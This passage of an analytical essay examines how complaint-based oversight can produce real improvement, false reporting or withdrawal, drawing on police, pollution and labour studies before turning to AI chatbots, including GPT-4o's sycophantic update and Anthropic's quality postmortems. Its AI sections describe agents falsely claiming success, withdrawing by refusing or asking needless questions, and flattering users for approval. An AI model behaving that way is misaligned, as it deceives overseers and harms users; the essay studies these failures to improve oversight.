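Sometimes no penalty from suspects' complaints, whatever its size, will make an officer police carefully. If force were worth 6 to the officer instead of 1.8, he would go straight from using force to staying away as *S* increased. Careful policing could be his best choice only if victims also had some influence.

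Even serious crimes in Los Angeles led to an arrest only about 20% of the time, so a victim whose case went nowhere probably had very little way to tell whether the police had neglected it. In the first quarter of 2005, the police department upheld 71 complaints for neglect of duty, but only 9 concerned a failure to investigate properly. Most of the others were about breaches of procedure.

Drug dealing and prostitution often have no victim to complain. If victims' complaints had been keeping officers at work, arrests for these crimes should have fallen much more than other arrests. Narcotics arrests did fall more, but the difference was small, and a comparison across stations found no strong pattern. Prendergast takes this as a sign that victims had little influence over any kind of policing. The result fits his model, but a general loss of morale that reduced all arrests about equally could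 also explain it.

He recommends strengthening suspects' and victims' oversight together, for instance with random checks of unsolved cases. Judging by the equations, reducing *e* would be another remedy. If investigators never mistook careful policing for abuse, and careful encounters never got out of hand, a heavy penalty for force would give a careful officer no reason to withdraw.

### Chicago's more favorable results

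Research on Chicago has found that oversight can reduce misconduct without causing officers to do less policing. In *The Effect of Police Oversight on Crime and Allegations of Misconduct*, Ba and Rivera (2019) found that serious complaints fell significantly after the police union sent officers memos about the consequences of complaints. They found no effect on crime or on officers' effort. A later version of this work, in Rivera's doctoral thesis, *Essays on the Economics of Policing and Crime* (2023), describes two increases in oversight, both connected to unexpected court rulings, that caused almost no public reaction. After a major scandal, by contrast, stops and use of force declined, and crime rose without an equivalent rise in arrests.

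Ba and Rivera argue that studies based on scandals confuse the effects of oversight with those of public outrage. This is a reasonable objection to the 1998 evidence from Los Angeles, but it applies less to the 2002 change, which happened quietly.

The results from the two cities may be compatible. In Prendergast's model, a modest increase in *S* improves policing and only a large one causes withdrawal. Chicago investigated a complaint only after the complainant signed a sworn statement, whereas in Los Angeles an unproven complaint could hold up an officer's career for months. But these studies don't measure *S* directly, so the model could be made to fit either result after the fact.

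Other studies point in several directions:

- Rozema and Schanzenbach, whose abstract appears in the Invisible Institute's *Academic work citing CPDP*, found that a Chicago officer's misconduct fell after the city upheld an allegation against him, with no sign that he disengaged from his work.
- *Strengthening Police Oversight* (2022) compared Chicago officers whose complaints went, more or less by chance, to stricter or more lenient supervising investigators. Officers with stricter supervisors received fewer new complaints in the first three months. They also made more arrests before a scandal, but this effect reversed afterwards.
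- Mikdash (2023) found that internal oversight changed neither officers' effort nor their use of force, even when the penalty was a suspension.

A fall in police activity isn't always a loss. *The Relationship between Officer Misconduct and Conviction-less Arrests* (Ba, Rim and Rivera, 2024) found that publishing complaint records reduced arrests that led to no conviction, but officers with little history of misconduct responded most and those with the worst records responded least. *What Does Federal Oversight Do to Policing and Public Safety?* (Campbell, 2025) found that Seattle officers made far fewer stops during a federal investigation, with no detectable effect on public safety. A drop in arrests or stops therefore shows that officers are doing less, but whether the missing work was useful has to be checked separately.

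Ba (2020), in *Going the Extra Mile*, studied what happens when complaining about the police becomes harder. Chicago required people who complained to sign a sworn statement in person at a single office. In December 2011 the oversight agency moved that office about five miles, which lengthened the trip for people on the South Side and shortened it for others. An increase of one standard deviation in distance reduced signing by 6.2% for complaints about abuses such as excessive force, and by 16.3% for complaints that the police had failed to provide a service.

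The people most easily deterred from complaining were therefore those who wanted the police to do more, like the victims in Prendergast's model. Ba estimates that dropping the signature rule would increase investigations of service complaints by about 38%, but of serious abuse complaints by only 5%.

In non-white areas, police also used force more often when the office was farther away. This resembles the neglect of people who seldom complain, since police treated people worse where complaining was harder. Ba says that most officers didn't know about the move, at least at first. If they did respond to it, they may have been reacting to the number of complaints they received, without knowing why it had changed. A trained model would adjust in much the same way.

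### Readings just under the legal limit

Unlike the officers in these studies, who had no exact number of complaints to stay below, factories have exact limits on pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential must hire an auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared these reports with independent measurements at the same plants.

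The auditors' reports showed a sharp cluster of readings just inside the limit. For particulate matter, 73% of readings were between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum, and only 7% were above it. In the independent checks, 19% of readings were in that range and 59% were over the limit. The cluster therefore came from false reporting rather than from plants keeping their emissions just below the limit.

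The plants chose and paid their auditors, so an auditor with a reputation for strictness could lose business. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors probably never took the measurements they reported. An invented number just under the limit cost little to produce and was unlikely to attract attention.

Duflo and colleagues then tested a different system in an experiment with 473 plants. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid the auditors a flat fee from a central fund. Independent engineers rechecked 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, the more accurate auditors also earned more.

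False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. The share of particulate readings just under the limit fell to 39%, still well above the 14% that independent checks found at these plants. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring better auditors. The experiment can't separate the effects of the individual changes, although reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began.

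The plants responded by polluting less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, though a few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that difference. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this. Plants that exceeded the limit by less than half received its most severe sanctions in under 10% of cases, compared with more than 70% for plants at over ten times the limit. In practice, then, the regulator's threshold for action was well above the legal limit. Once the reports became more accurate, the plants most likely to face severe penalties cleaned up, while plants slightly over the limit had little reason to.

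### Cleaner air on the days that count

Many US air-quality monitors run only one day in six, on a schedule that the Environmental Protection Agency publishes in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used 13 years of satellite data to compare the air around these monitors on days when they were running and days when they were off.

Particulate pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days than on unmonitored days. The gap was more than 7% in counties where recent pollution had come close to the legal standard, and almost zero in the same counties after a period of clean air. Zou found no gap around monitors that ran every day, and the gap disappeared when a monitor that ran every sixth day shut down permanently.

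This is the closest match in these studies to what the theory of limits predicts. Counties made an extra effort only when the limit was about to bind. The air was cleaner on monitored days, so this wasn't false reporting, but the measurements made the other five days look cleaner than they were.

Because the regulator judges whole counties, a single factory would gain little by timing its pollution on its own. Local governments may have helped coordinate the timing. Zou found that they were 10% more likely to issue a public air-quality warning, which asks people to reduce pollution, on days when the monitors were running.

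Some monitors also seem to miss high-pollution days altogether. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested more than 1,300 monitors for shutdowns that coincided with pollution alerts. They found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on alert days. Such missing readings can make a county look cleaner than it is.

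### The spam-complaint limit

Email has an explicit complaint threshold. Since February 2024, Gmail and Yahoo have required bulk senders to keep spam complaints below 0.3%, or 3 for every 1,000 messages. Google advises them to stay below 0.1%. A sender with too many complaints risks having its messages go to spam folders.

No public data seem to show whether senders cluster just below 0.3%. Google shows each sender its own complaint rate, but a proper test would need the rates of many senders, preferably from before and after the rule began. Any cluster might also be blurred because, according to Google's guidance, delivery already suffers above 0.1%, and because a sender can't predict exactly how many people will complain about a message.

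The complaint rate can also fall without any improvement in the mail. Google counts complaints as a share of messages that reach the inboxes of active users. If Gmail sends most of a company's mail to the spam folder, few people will see and report it, so the company's complaint rate may look low.

Yahoo offers a service that tells senders which recipients have complained, so that senders can stop emailing those people. This helps the people who complained, but a company that removes only them can keep sending unwanted mail to everyone who deletes it without reporting it. Its complaint rate will still fall, just as complaints fell to zero in the worked example when the system could identify the complainers.

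### What carries over to trained models

A fall in complaints or violations can come from real improvement, false reporting or withdrawal. A developer would need different measurements to recognize each of them in an AI system:

| Response | How it might look in an AI system | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | The agent makes fewer mistakes on the same work | Independent checks of the results, including on tasks it doesn't expect anyone to check |
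| False reporting | The agent claims success, or a lenient grader passes bad work | A second measurement that neither the agent nor the grader controls |
| Withdrawal | The agent refuses, asks needless questions or avoids risky steps | A count of useful work completed, alongside the complaints |

Composer's habit of putting off edits was a form of withdrawal. A chatbot could withdraw less visibly by no longer pointing out users' mistakes. A user may vote down a correction, but she is unlikely to complain about a mistake the chatbot doesn't mention.

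Users sometimes vote down correct answers, so training also has an equivalent of *e*, the chance that careful work draws a penalty. A heavier penalty for complaints therefore also punishes good work more, which makes doing less more attractive.

The Gujarat audits suggest caution in interpreting any cluster of scores just above a pass mark. The model may be doing the minimum, or the grader may be passing borderline work when in doubt. Rechecking a random sample of the work can distinguish between these explanations.

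Some of the human response may not carry over to AI models. Chicago officers changed their behavior after reading a memo, but a memo may not change a model in training if its rewards stay the same. Officers may also keep working out of professional pride when complaints make the work risky, and a model will do so only if its training has given it a comparable reason.

A developer's written rules may also differ from the penalties it applies, as the pollution regulator's did in Gujarat. A chatbot's policy might forbid small factual errors while its training penalizes only errors serious enough to make users complain.

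## Surveys: how much harm is never reported

Complaints alone don't reveal the reporting rate. To estimate it, an overseer has to measure bad experiences independently, usually with a survey, and then calculate

reporting rate = harmed people who complained ÷ all harmed people.

Suppose a survey suggests that 5,000 users had a serious problem last month, and 100 of them complained. The reporting rate is 2%, so each complaint stands for about 50 people.

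The number of harmed people is hard to estimate from a survey. People forget small problems, which makes the reporting rate look too high, and remember old ones as more recent, which makes it look too low. The survey may count things as harm that the complaint system doesn't, or the reverse. People who answer surveys may differ from those who don't. Respondents can only describe problems they noticed, so a survey misses some of the same harm that complaints miss.

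### Shoppers and workers

In early 1975, interviewers telephoned 2,419 people in 34 US cities and asked about their households' recent purchases of 34 common products and services. *Consumer Response to Unsatisfactory Purchases* (Best and Andreasen, 1977) reports that households complained about roughly a third of the problems they noticed.

That figure depends on what counts as a problem. When a respondent was satisfied with a purchase, the interviewer asked how it could have been better, and about one time in six the answer revealed a problem. Prices were rising fast in 1975, so many of these respondents said only that the item should have cost less. Excluding problems that were only about price, the reporting rate is 42% overall, 52% for problems with purchases the respondent had rated unsatisfactory, and 33% for problems that came up only after the extra question.

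Nearly all these complaints went to the seller or manufacturer. Only 1.2% of problems reached anyone else, such as a court, a consumer agency or the Better Business Bureau. In another 6% of cases, the household just switched brands or sellers, or stopped buying the item, without telling the seller why.

Workers also complain mostly to the company. In *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints*, Weil, Costa and Schneider (2026) surveyed US retail and food service workers and found that 38% had experienced violations of labor standards. About one in four of those affected (26.5%) complained, mainly to management, and about one in 70 (1.4%) reported the violation to a state or federal agency.

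*Improving Workplace Conditions through Strategic Enforcement* (Weil, 2010), a report to the US Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division, cites earlier work by Weil and Amanda Pyles that found about 130 overtime violations for every complaint. Weil calls this estimate conservative and says the ratio varies enormously between industries. If each complaint concerns one violation, the estimate implies that about 0.8% of violations are reported. But one worker's complaint can lead an inspector to check the whole workplace, so a larger share may come to light.

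A low reporting rate matters more when complaints do not rise and fall with violations. *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies* found that, for federal wage and safety laws, compliance explained only a small part of complaint activity. Yet complaints prompted 76% of the Wage and Hour Division's investigations in 2008, according to Weil. Inspectors were therefore likely to overlook some industries with many violations and spend time on others with few.

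The share of workers who experience violations also varies widely between surveys. *Compliance and the Complaint Gap* (Schneider, Kuhlman and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 980 workers at large service companies in California. More than nine in ten had experienced at least one violation, according to Harvard Kennedy School, compared with 38% in the 2026 study. California has some of the country's strictest labor laws, so more practices count as violations there, and the two surveys probably didn't ask about the same ones. If the same share of all workers complained in both surveys, the reporting rate among those with violations would be less than half as high under the California definition.

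### The Instagram survey

Arturo Bejar led Facebook's work on user safety until 2015 and returned as a consultant to Instagram from 2019 to 2021. In October 2021 he emailed Mark Zuckerberg about a gap between the harm people experienced and the harm the company measured. In the email, which is included in Bejar's *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* (2023), he wrote that 51% of Instagram users had a bad or harmful experience in the past seven days, that 1% of those people reported it, and that 2% of the reports got the content removed. Out of a million users, 510,000 would have a bad experience, 5,100 would report it, and about 100 would get the content removed.

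Slides from Instagram (2024), made public as a court exhibit, describe a mid-2021 survey with almost the same headline figure, 51.6%. Each respondent answered questions about five issues drawn at random from a list of 22. The list included serious issues, such as bullying and unwanted sexual advances, but also too many ads, app crashes, and too few people seeing one's posts.

If the 51% in Bejar's email comes from this survey, it includes problems such as app crashes, which don't lead people to report posts, so people probably report harmful content more than 1% of the time. But respondents who answered about all 22 issues would have mentioned more bad experiences, which would lower the rate. It is also unclear from the email whether the 1% comes from survey answers or from Instagram's records. The 1% figure is good evidence that people report very little of what bothers them, but it isn't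 a reporting rate for harassment or any other particular harm.

To reduce recall errors, the researchers let respondents answer "Yes, but more than 7 days ago," an option Meta had used in an earlier survey because people asked only about the past week tend to include older incidents. But only 67.5% of respondents finished the survey.

One of Bejar's own figures used the wrong denominator. He wrote in his email that 24.4% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week. *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), prepared for a US Senate subcommittee, gives the researchers' corrected figure of 13%. The 24.4% was a share of only those teenagers who had had some bad experience. In the slides, that group made up 54% of respondents aged 13 to 15, and 54% of 24.4% is about 13%.

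Most people with a bad experience did something other than report it. The slides list blocking or muting the account as the most common response, followed by closing Instagram. Blocking may solve the problem for one person, but the blocked user can still harass others, as Bejar pointed out to Zuckerberg.

Bejar also blames the reporting tools. In September 2023, neither he nor the teenagers he knew could find a way for a minor to flag a conversation as containing unwanted sexual advances. Years earlier, his team at Facebook had rewritten a set of questions for teenagers who needed help, using wording tested with teenagers. The share of 13- and 14-year-olds who completed the questions rose from 11% to 82%, even though the new version had more steps. These figures presumably cover only teenagers who had started to ask for help, so they aren't reporting rates either, but they suggest that much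 of the underreporting was due to the form.

### How often chatbot users vote

Chatbots make complaining easy by putting a thumbs-down button under each answer, but few people press it. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 programmers at Google who used an internal coding chatbot. Over nine weeks, they wrote about 36,000 messages and voted up or down on about 200 replies, or 0.6%. Only 2% of conversations contained a vote.

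To find dissatisfaction that the votes missed, Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the tone of each message that followed a reply. About 7% of all messages sounded negative and 1% positive. Only 32 votes were on replies that also drew a clearly negative or positive message. Even if all 32 were thumbs-down votes on replies that drew negative messages, they would cover about 1.3% of the roughly 2,500 negative messages.

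The tone of a message is a rough measure of dissatisfaction. In a small check, human raters agreed with 85% of the model's negative labels, and some negative messages may only have asked for a refinement. The method also misses people who gave up after one message, because they left no reaction to judge. A third of conversations had only one user message. The users were professionals who regularly used the tool at work, and people using a general chatbot at home may vote more or less often.

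Some dissatisfied programmers seem to have stopped using the chatbot, like the shoppers who switched brands. Programmers whose messages were more negative in the first month were slightly less likely to use it in the second (a correlation of 0.15).

Satisfied users rarely give feedback either. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in 1.25% of user messages to chatbots and explains that people often end the conversation once they have what they want. A conversation that ends without feedback could therefore have succeeded or failed.

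### Whose complaints are missing

The surveys show large differences in how likely people are to complain, both between kinds of harm and between kinds of people, so a developer can't rely on complaints even to compare one problem with another.

Best and Andreasen's survey gives no reporting rate for the least visible harm, because it excluded defects that buyers could hardly detect, such as cars that protect people badly in a crash, harmful substances in food, and unnecessary surgery. Of the problems that households noticed, they complained about 66% of the clear-cut ones, such as a broken product or a billing error, but 42% of those that took some judgment, such as poor design or durability.

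Sometimes the provider controls the evidence. In a survey of workers in three US cities, 57% did not receive legally required pay stubs (Insurance Journal, 2009). Missing overtime is harder to notice without a pay stub. Users of AI agents have a similar problem when the agent's own summary is their only record of what it did.

Small losses also go unreported. In the 1975 survey, households complained about 58% of problems that were usually costly and affected expensive purchases, but only 32% of low-cost problems with cheap purchases. A chatbot that wastes two minutes of each user's time would fall in the second group, however much time it wastes in total.

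People who depend on a provider have more to lose by complaining. In the three-city survey, 43% of workers who complained experienced illegal retaliation. Schneider and colleagues note that the workers in the worst conditions are often the most afraid to use their rights, so silence may be most common where harm is greatest. Protection seems to make people more willing to complain. In the 2026 survey, union members complained to the government at eight times the rate of other workers, although the two groups may differ in other ways.

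Deference may have a similar effect. Households complained about 66% of problems with appliance repairs but 33% of problems with medical or dental care and 29% of those with legal services. Best and Andreasen suggest that people feel it is inappropriate to complain about a doctor or lawyer. Patients and clients may also be less sure that anything went wrong. Either explanation could apply to someone who treats a chatbot as an expert.

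Households complained about 59% of problems with expensive products when they were paying over a long period, and 48% when they had paid in cash. Buyers who still owe money have some power over the seller because they can threaten to stop paying, though regular contact with the seller may also make complaining easier.

People may also stay silent because they expect nothing to come of a complaint. Sellers resolved 62% of complaints about clear-cut problems to the household's satisfaction, compared with 50% of those that required judgment and 36% of those about design. Design made up 11.6% of the problems people noticed but only 6.4% of complaints. This fits that explanation, but design flaws are also harder to describe than a broken handle.

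Income and education affected how often households noticed problems and how often they complained about them. Households with the lowest social status noticed problems with 15.8% of their purchases and complained about 38% of those problems. The highest-status households noticed problems with 21.6% and complained about 46%. That works out to 61 complaints per 1,000 purchases from the lowest-status households and 99 from the highest. Best and Andreasen doubt that poorer households were buying better goods. They think it more likely that these households expected shoddy goods or felt powerless to object.

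Among households that complained, status made no significant difference to how often they were satisfied with the outcome. A company could therefore treat every complaint fairly and still fix far more problems for its richer customers. A system trained on complaints could do the same without any information about income, by improving whatever the people who complain care about.

Complaint rates also differed by race. Among the highest-status households, white respondents complained about 46% of the problems they noticed and Black respondents about 42%, but the figure for Black respondents comes from only 34 households.

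The evidence on language and age is weaker. Weil lists immigration status and not knowing one's rights among the reasons workers stay silent, and both may often accompany limited English. Instagram's survey found bad experiences among 57% of users aged 16 and 17 and 31% of those aged 45 or older, but this shows who has bad experiences, or at least who remembers them, not who reports them.

### Harm that earns a thumbs-up

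The people in these surveys knew something had gone wrong. A chatbot can also harm people in ways they enjoy, for example by agreeing with a false belief or making a decision they would rather avoid.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a privacy-preserving analysis tool to look for potentially disempowering conversations among 1.5 million with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They counted a conversation if it could distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace her moral judgments with the chatbot's, or lead her to hand over actions that ought to reflect her own values. The count doesn't establish actual harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user went on to believe or do.

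In some conversations, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it declared a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and recommended what to do about the relationship. Some users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, including the emojis, and how many hours to wait before sending them. They came back for the next instruction over 50 to 100 exchanges or more.

The most common kind of severe case, severe distortion of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, though rates were higher on personal subjects such as relationships. Because so many people use chatbots, even this low rate can affect many of them.

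Sharma and colleagues then examined conversations that users had given feedback on. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential received thumbs-up votes at a higher rate than the baseline.

Some users who sent messages written by Claude later came back to say they regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me." If they had upvoted a message when it looked perfect, that vote would still count as praise.

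These ratings don't prove that users prefer to be harmed. They come only from people who chose to vote, who may not be typical. Meta's work on chat characters found that the balance of positive and negative votes varies between kinds of conversation, so the subject may explain part of the difference. Some of the conversations may also have helped, since a user whose partner really is abusive may be better off hearing it plainly. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others, and they don't regard all deference as harmful.

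The same caution applies to changes over time. In the feedback data, potentially disempowering conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The cause could be a change in Claude, in the mix of people who leave feedback, or both, and Sharma and colleagues don't draw a conclusion.

They also tested whether a preference model, a type of reward model, would correct for users' tastes. The model had been trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. On a set of artificial prompts, it still sometimes preferred the more disempowering reply, so it didn't reliably discourage such replies.

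A higher reporting rate doesn't help detect this kind of harm. Suppose a chatbot flatters 100 people into bad decisions, and only two of them vote, both giving a thumbs-up. If the developer persuaded all 100 to vote, the result might be 100 thumbs-ups, which would make the developer even more confident in the flattery. Sharma and colleagues could detect the problem because they judged the conversations by a standard other than the user's approval.

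### Comparing the rates

Several of the reporting rates are close to 1%, probably by coincidence, because they measure very different things. Comparisons within one survey are more reliable, such as those between richer and poorer households in 1975, or between complaints to managers and to agencies in 2026.

| Setting | Independent measure | Complaints counted | Reporting rate | Why comparison is unsafe |
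|---|---|---|---|---|
| US household purchases, 1975 (Best and Andreasen) | Problems that households noticed | Complaints to sellers or others | About 33%, or 42% without price-only problems | Leaves out defects that buyers couldn't see |
| US retail and food service workers (Weil and colleagues) | Workers who described a violation | Complaints to anyone, mainly managers | 26.5% | Counts workers, not violations |
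| The same workers | The same | Reports to a state or federal agency | 1.4% | Most complaints stop at the manager |
| US overtime law (Weil) | Estimated violations | Complaints lodged | About 0.8% | One complaint can expose many violations |
| Instagram, 2021 (Bejar) | Users with a bad experience in the past week | Reports of content | 1% | Bad experiences may include ads and app crashes |
| Google's coding chatbot, 2025 (Nam and colleagues) | Messages with a negative tone | Thumbs votes | At most about 1.3% | Tone is a rough measure, and people who left are missing |
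| Claude, 2024–2025 (Sharma and colleagues) | Conversations judged potentially disempowering | Thumbs votes | None available; thumbs-up rate above baseline | Covers only conversations with feedback, and many users liked the replies |

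## Deployed chatbots: when user feedback misled developers and when it warned them

Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users upvote conversations that may harm them, and training on those votes could make such conversations more common. OpenAI ran into a similar problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week.

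### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI combined several changes in the update, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. They involved fresher data, the chatbot's memory of its users, and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

The combined update did well on most of OpenAI's automated tests. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their votes, preferences and usage with those of other users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four of them said users preferred the new version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

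The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team opened a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI's own account describes a vaguer warning. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off but were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing.

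OpenAI's release checks did not test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh favorable numbers against a few people's impressions. It relied on the numbers and released the update to everyone on April 24 and 25.

Users complained right away. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night, to reduce the flattery, it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

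### What OpenAI established about the cause

OpenAI states firmly what it changed, how the tests turned out and why it went ahead, but it is much less sure what caused the flattery. Its "early assessment" was that the changes may have combined to tip the model toward sycophancy. It believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user votes had probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

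Other accounts put more of the blame on user feedback. A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that investigated HH concluded that its training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

Training the same update without the vote signal and comparing the two versions would test directly whether the votes made it more flattering. Neither of OpenAI's posts describes such a test. Votes probably contributed, especially since simulated votes alone made a small chatbot more flattering in Williams and colleagues' experiments, but nobody has published an estimate of how much.

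The episode shows a model placating users. It doesn't show one settling just below the complaint threshold, because HH drew so many complaints that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

User feedback helped cause the fault and then helped expose it, possibly because people were judging different things at each stage. Someone who votes on a reply usually sees only ChatGPT's response to her own idea, and she may be pleased to read that the idea is brilliant. After the release, people could compare responses in public and see that everyone was getting the same praise. The people who complained loudest may also have had different tastes from those in the trial.

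OpenAI said it would respond by weighting long-term satisfaction heavily. Whether this helps depends on how the company measures satisfaction. Users in the trial were more likely to return to HH, so a measure based on return visits might have favored it too.

### Praise before the release, and a milder version after it

OpenAI had an earlier warning. In March 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. These users were delighted rather than complaining, so a count of thumbs-down votes would probably have missed them.

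GG, the version that OpenAI restored, was also sycophantic. Altman wrote publicly that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because it was better at math, science and coding than earlier versions. Complaints therefore led to the removal of the most blatantly sycophantic version, while a milder one remained the default for months. Below-threshold neglect can persist in this way, although here staff chose the version and had other reasons for doing so.

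Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The count doesn't show how many of these crises ChatGPT caused, or which version each person used. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and weren't yet searching conversations for signs of distress. When OpenAI later analyzed a sample of conversations, it found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people.

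In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Outside experts judged it safer, but some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI also let users choose a friendlier personality, which may be a reasonable compromise, since people can want a warmer chatbot without wanting a dishonest one. But a developer that only tried to minimize complaints would have been under pressure to undo the safety improvement.

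### What Anthropic's tests missed in 2025

Anthropic has published two reports on periods when its Claude models gave worse answers. Bugs and product decisions, rather than training on complaints, caused these faults. The reports are evidence of how well complaints detect faults, but not of what training on complaints produces.

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the systems that run its models. The first began on August 5, when about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model started going to servers meant for much longer texts. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made the problem worse. At the peak two days later, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misdirected.

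The other two bugs began in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The second sometimes made a model discard the most likely next word, and it appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated factors, such as whether engineers had turned on debugging tools.

Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A test that checks only the final answer could miss an error that Claude fixed along the way, while a user watching it work would see the error.

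Privacy rules also slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to users' conversations, particularly those that nobody had reported as feedback. A complaint therefore both alerted Anthropic to a problem and gave engineers an example to examine.

The complaints were hard to interpret too. Each bug produced different symptoms at different rates, and the trouble first looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). As a hypothetical example, users might complain about 1 in 1,000 ordinary answers and 1 in 100 degraded ones. If 0.8% of answers are degraded, complaints per 100,000 answers rise from 100 to about 107, which is easy to overlook. If 16% are degraded, they rise to about 244.

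Negative reports jumped on August 29, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them to that day's traffic change. It fixed the routing fault on September 4, six days after the jump and 30 days after the fault began, though the fix took another two weeks to reach every platform. In its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it identify and isolate the bugs.

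Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on its live systems. This is police-patrol oversight, which means checking routinely for problems instead of waiting for complaints. It fits Anthropic's privacy rules because the company can send test questions through those systems without reading anyone's conversations.

### Faster replies and less reasoning

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a new wave of complaints to three changes, which the company had reversed or fixed after 34, 15 and 4 days.

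Anthropic made the first change in response to complaints. In February, it had released its Opus 4.6 model in Claude Code with reasoning effort set to high. Some users complained that the model thought for so long that the program appeared frozen, and that it used too many tokens. In Anthropic's tests, the model was much faster on most tasks at medium effort and only slightly less intelligent. On March 4, Anthropic made medium the default.

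Users notice a frozen screen, but they may not notice that a model has thought less carefully about their code. The change improved a visible quality and worsened a less visible one, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts when two tasks compete for the same resources. People chose this change, so it wasn't a result of training, but training on the same complaints could push a model in the same direction.

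Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting more prominent so that people could raise it, but most stayed on medium. Many people never change a default, so this didn't mean they were satisfied. After more complaints, Anthropic restored high effort as the default on April 7.

Critics suspected another motive. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had quietly lowered the effort level to save tokens, and *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) described widespread speculation that the company was short of computing power. Anthropic acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure but said it never deliberately degrades its models, and that a message in the product had explained the change. The public evidence doesn't settle whether saving computing power played a part, but if it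 did, the case would look more like the worked example, in which neglect brings a net benefit until people complain.

The second change, on March 26, contained a bug. Anthropic meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, Claude Code kept clearing it on every later turn, so Claude continued working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Code reviews by people and AI, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's staff all missed the bug. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug from staff in most sessions, even when they tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

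The third change, added on April 16, was an instruction for Claude to keep its comments between steps to 25 words or fewer. Several weeks of tests had shown no decline in performance. During the investigation prompted by user complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests with individual lines of the prompt removed, and one of them showed a 3% drop in performance from the instruction. Anthropic withdrew it on April 20.

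Anthropic credited the people who used Claude Code's feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, one user, Stella Laurenzo, analyzed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic's report doesn't confirm all her claims, but the symptoms she described closely match the faults Anthropic found.

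Before that report, according to Nolan, Anthropic had implied in its early messages that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Anthropic says that it began investigating in early March but at first had trouble telling the reports apart from normal variation in feedback, and that neither its tests nor its own use of the product reproduced the faults.

Complaints about a decline also don't reveal faults that were there all along. Nolan cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with around 30% for OpenAI's models. The much older Opus 4.1 had a rate of 51%, so users had no drop to notice. When an AI agent works as one step in an automated process, nobody may be watching to complain. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a drop in quality may then go unnoticed until several tasks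 later.

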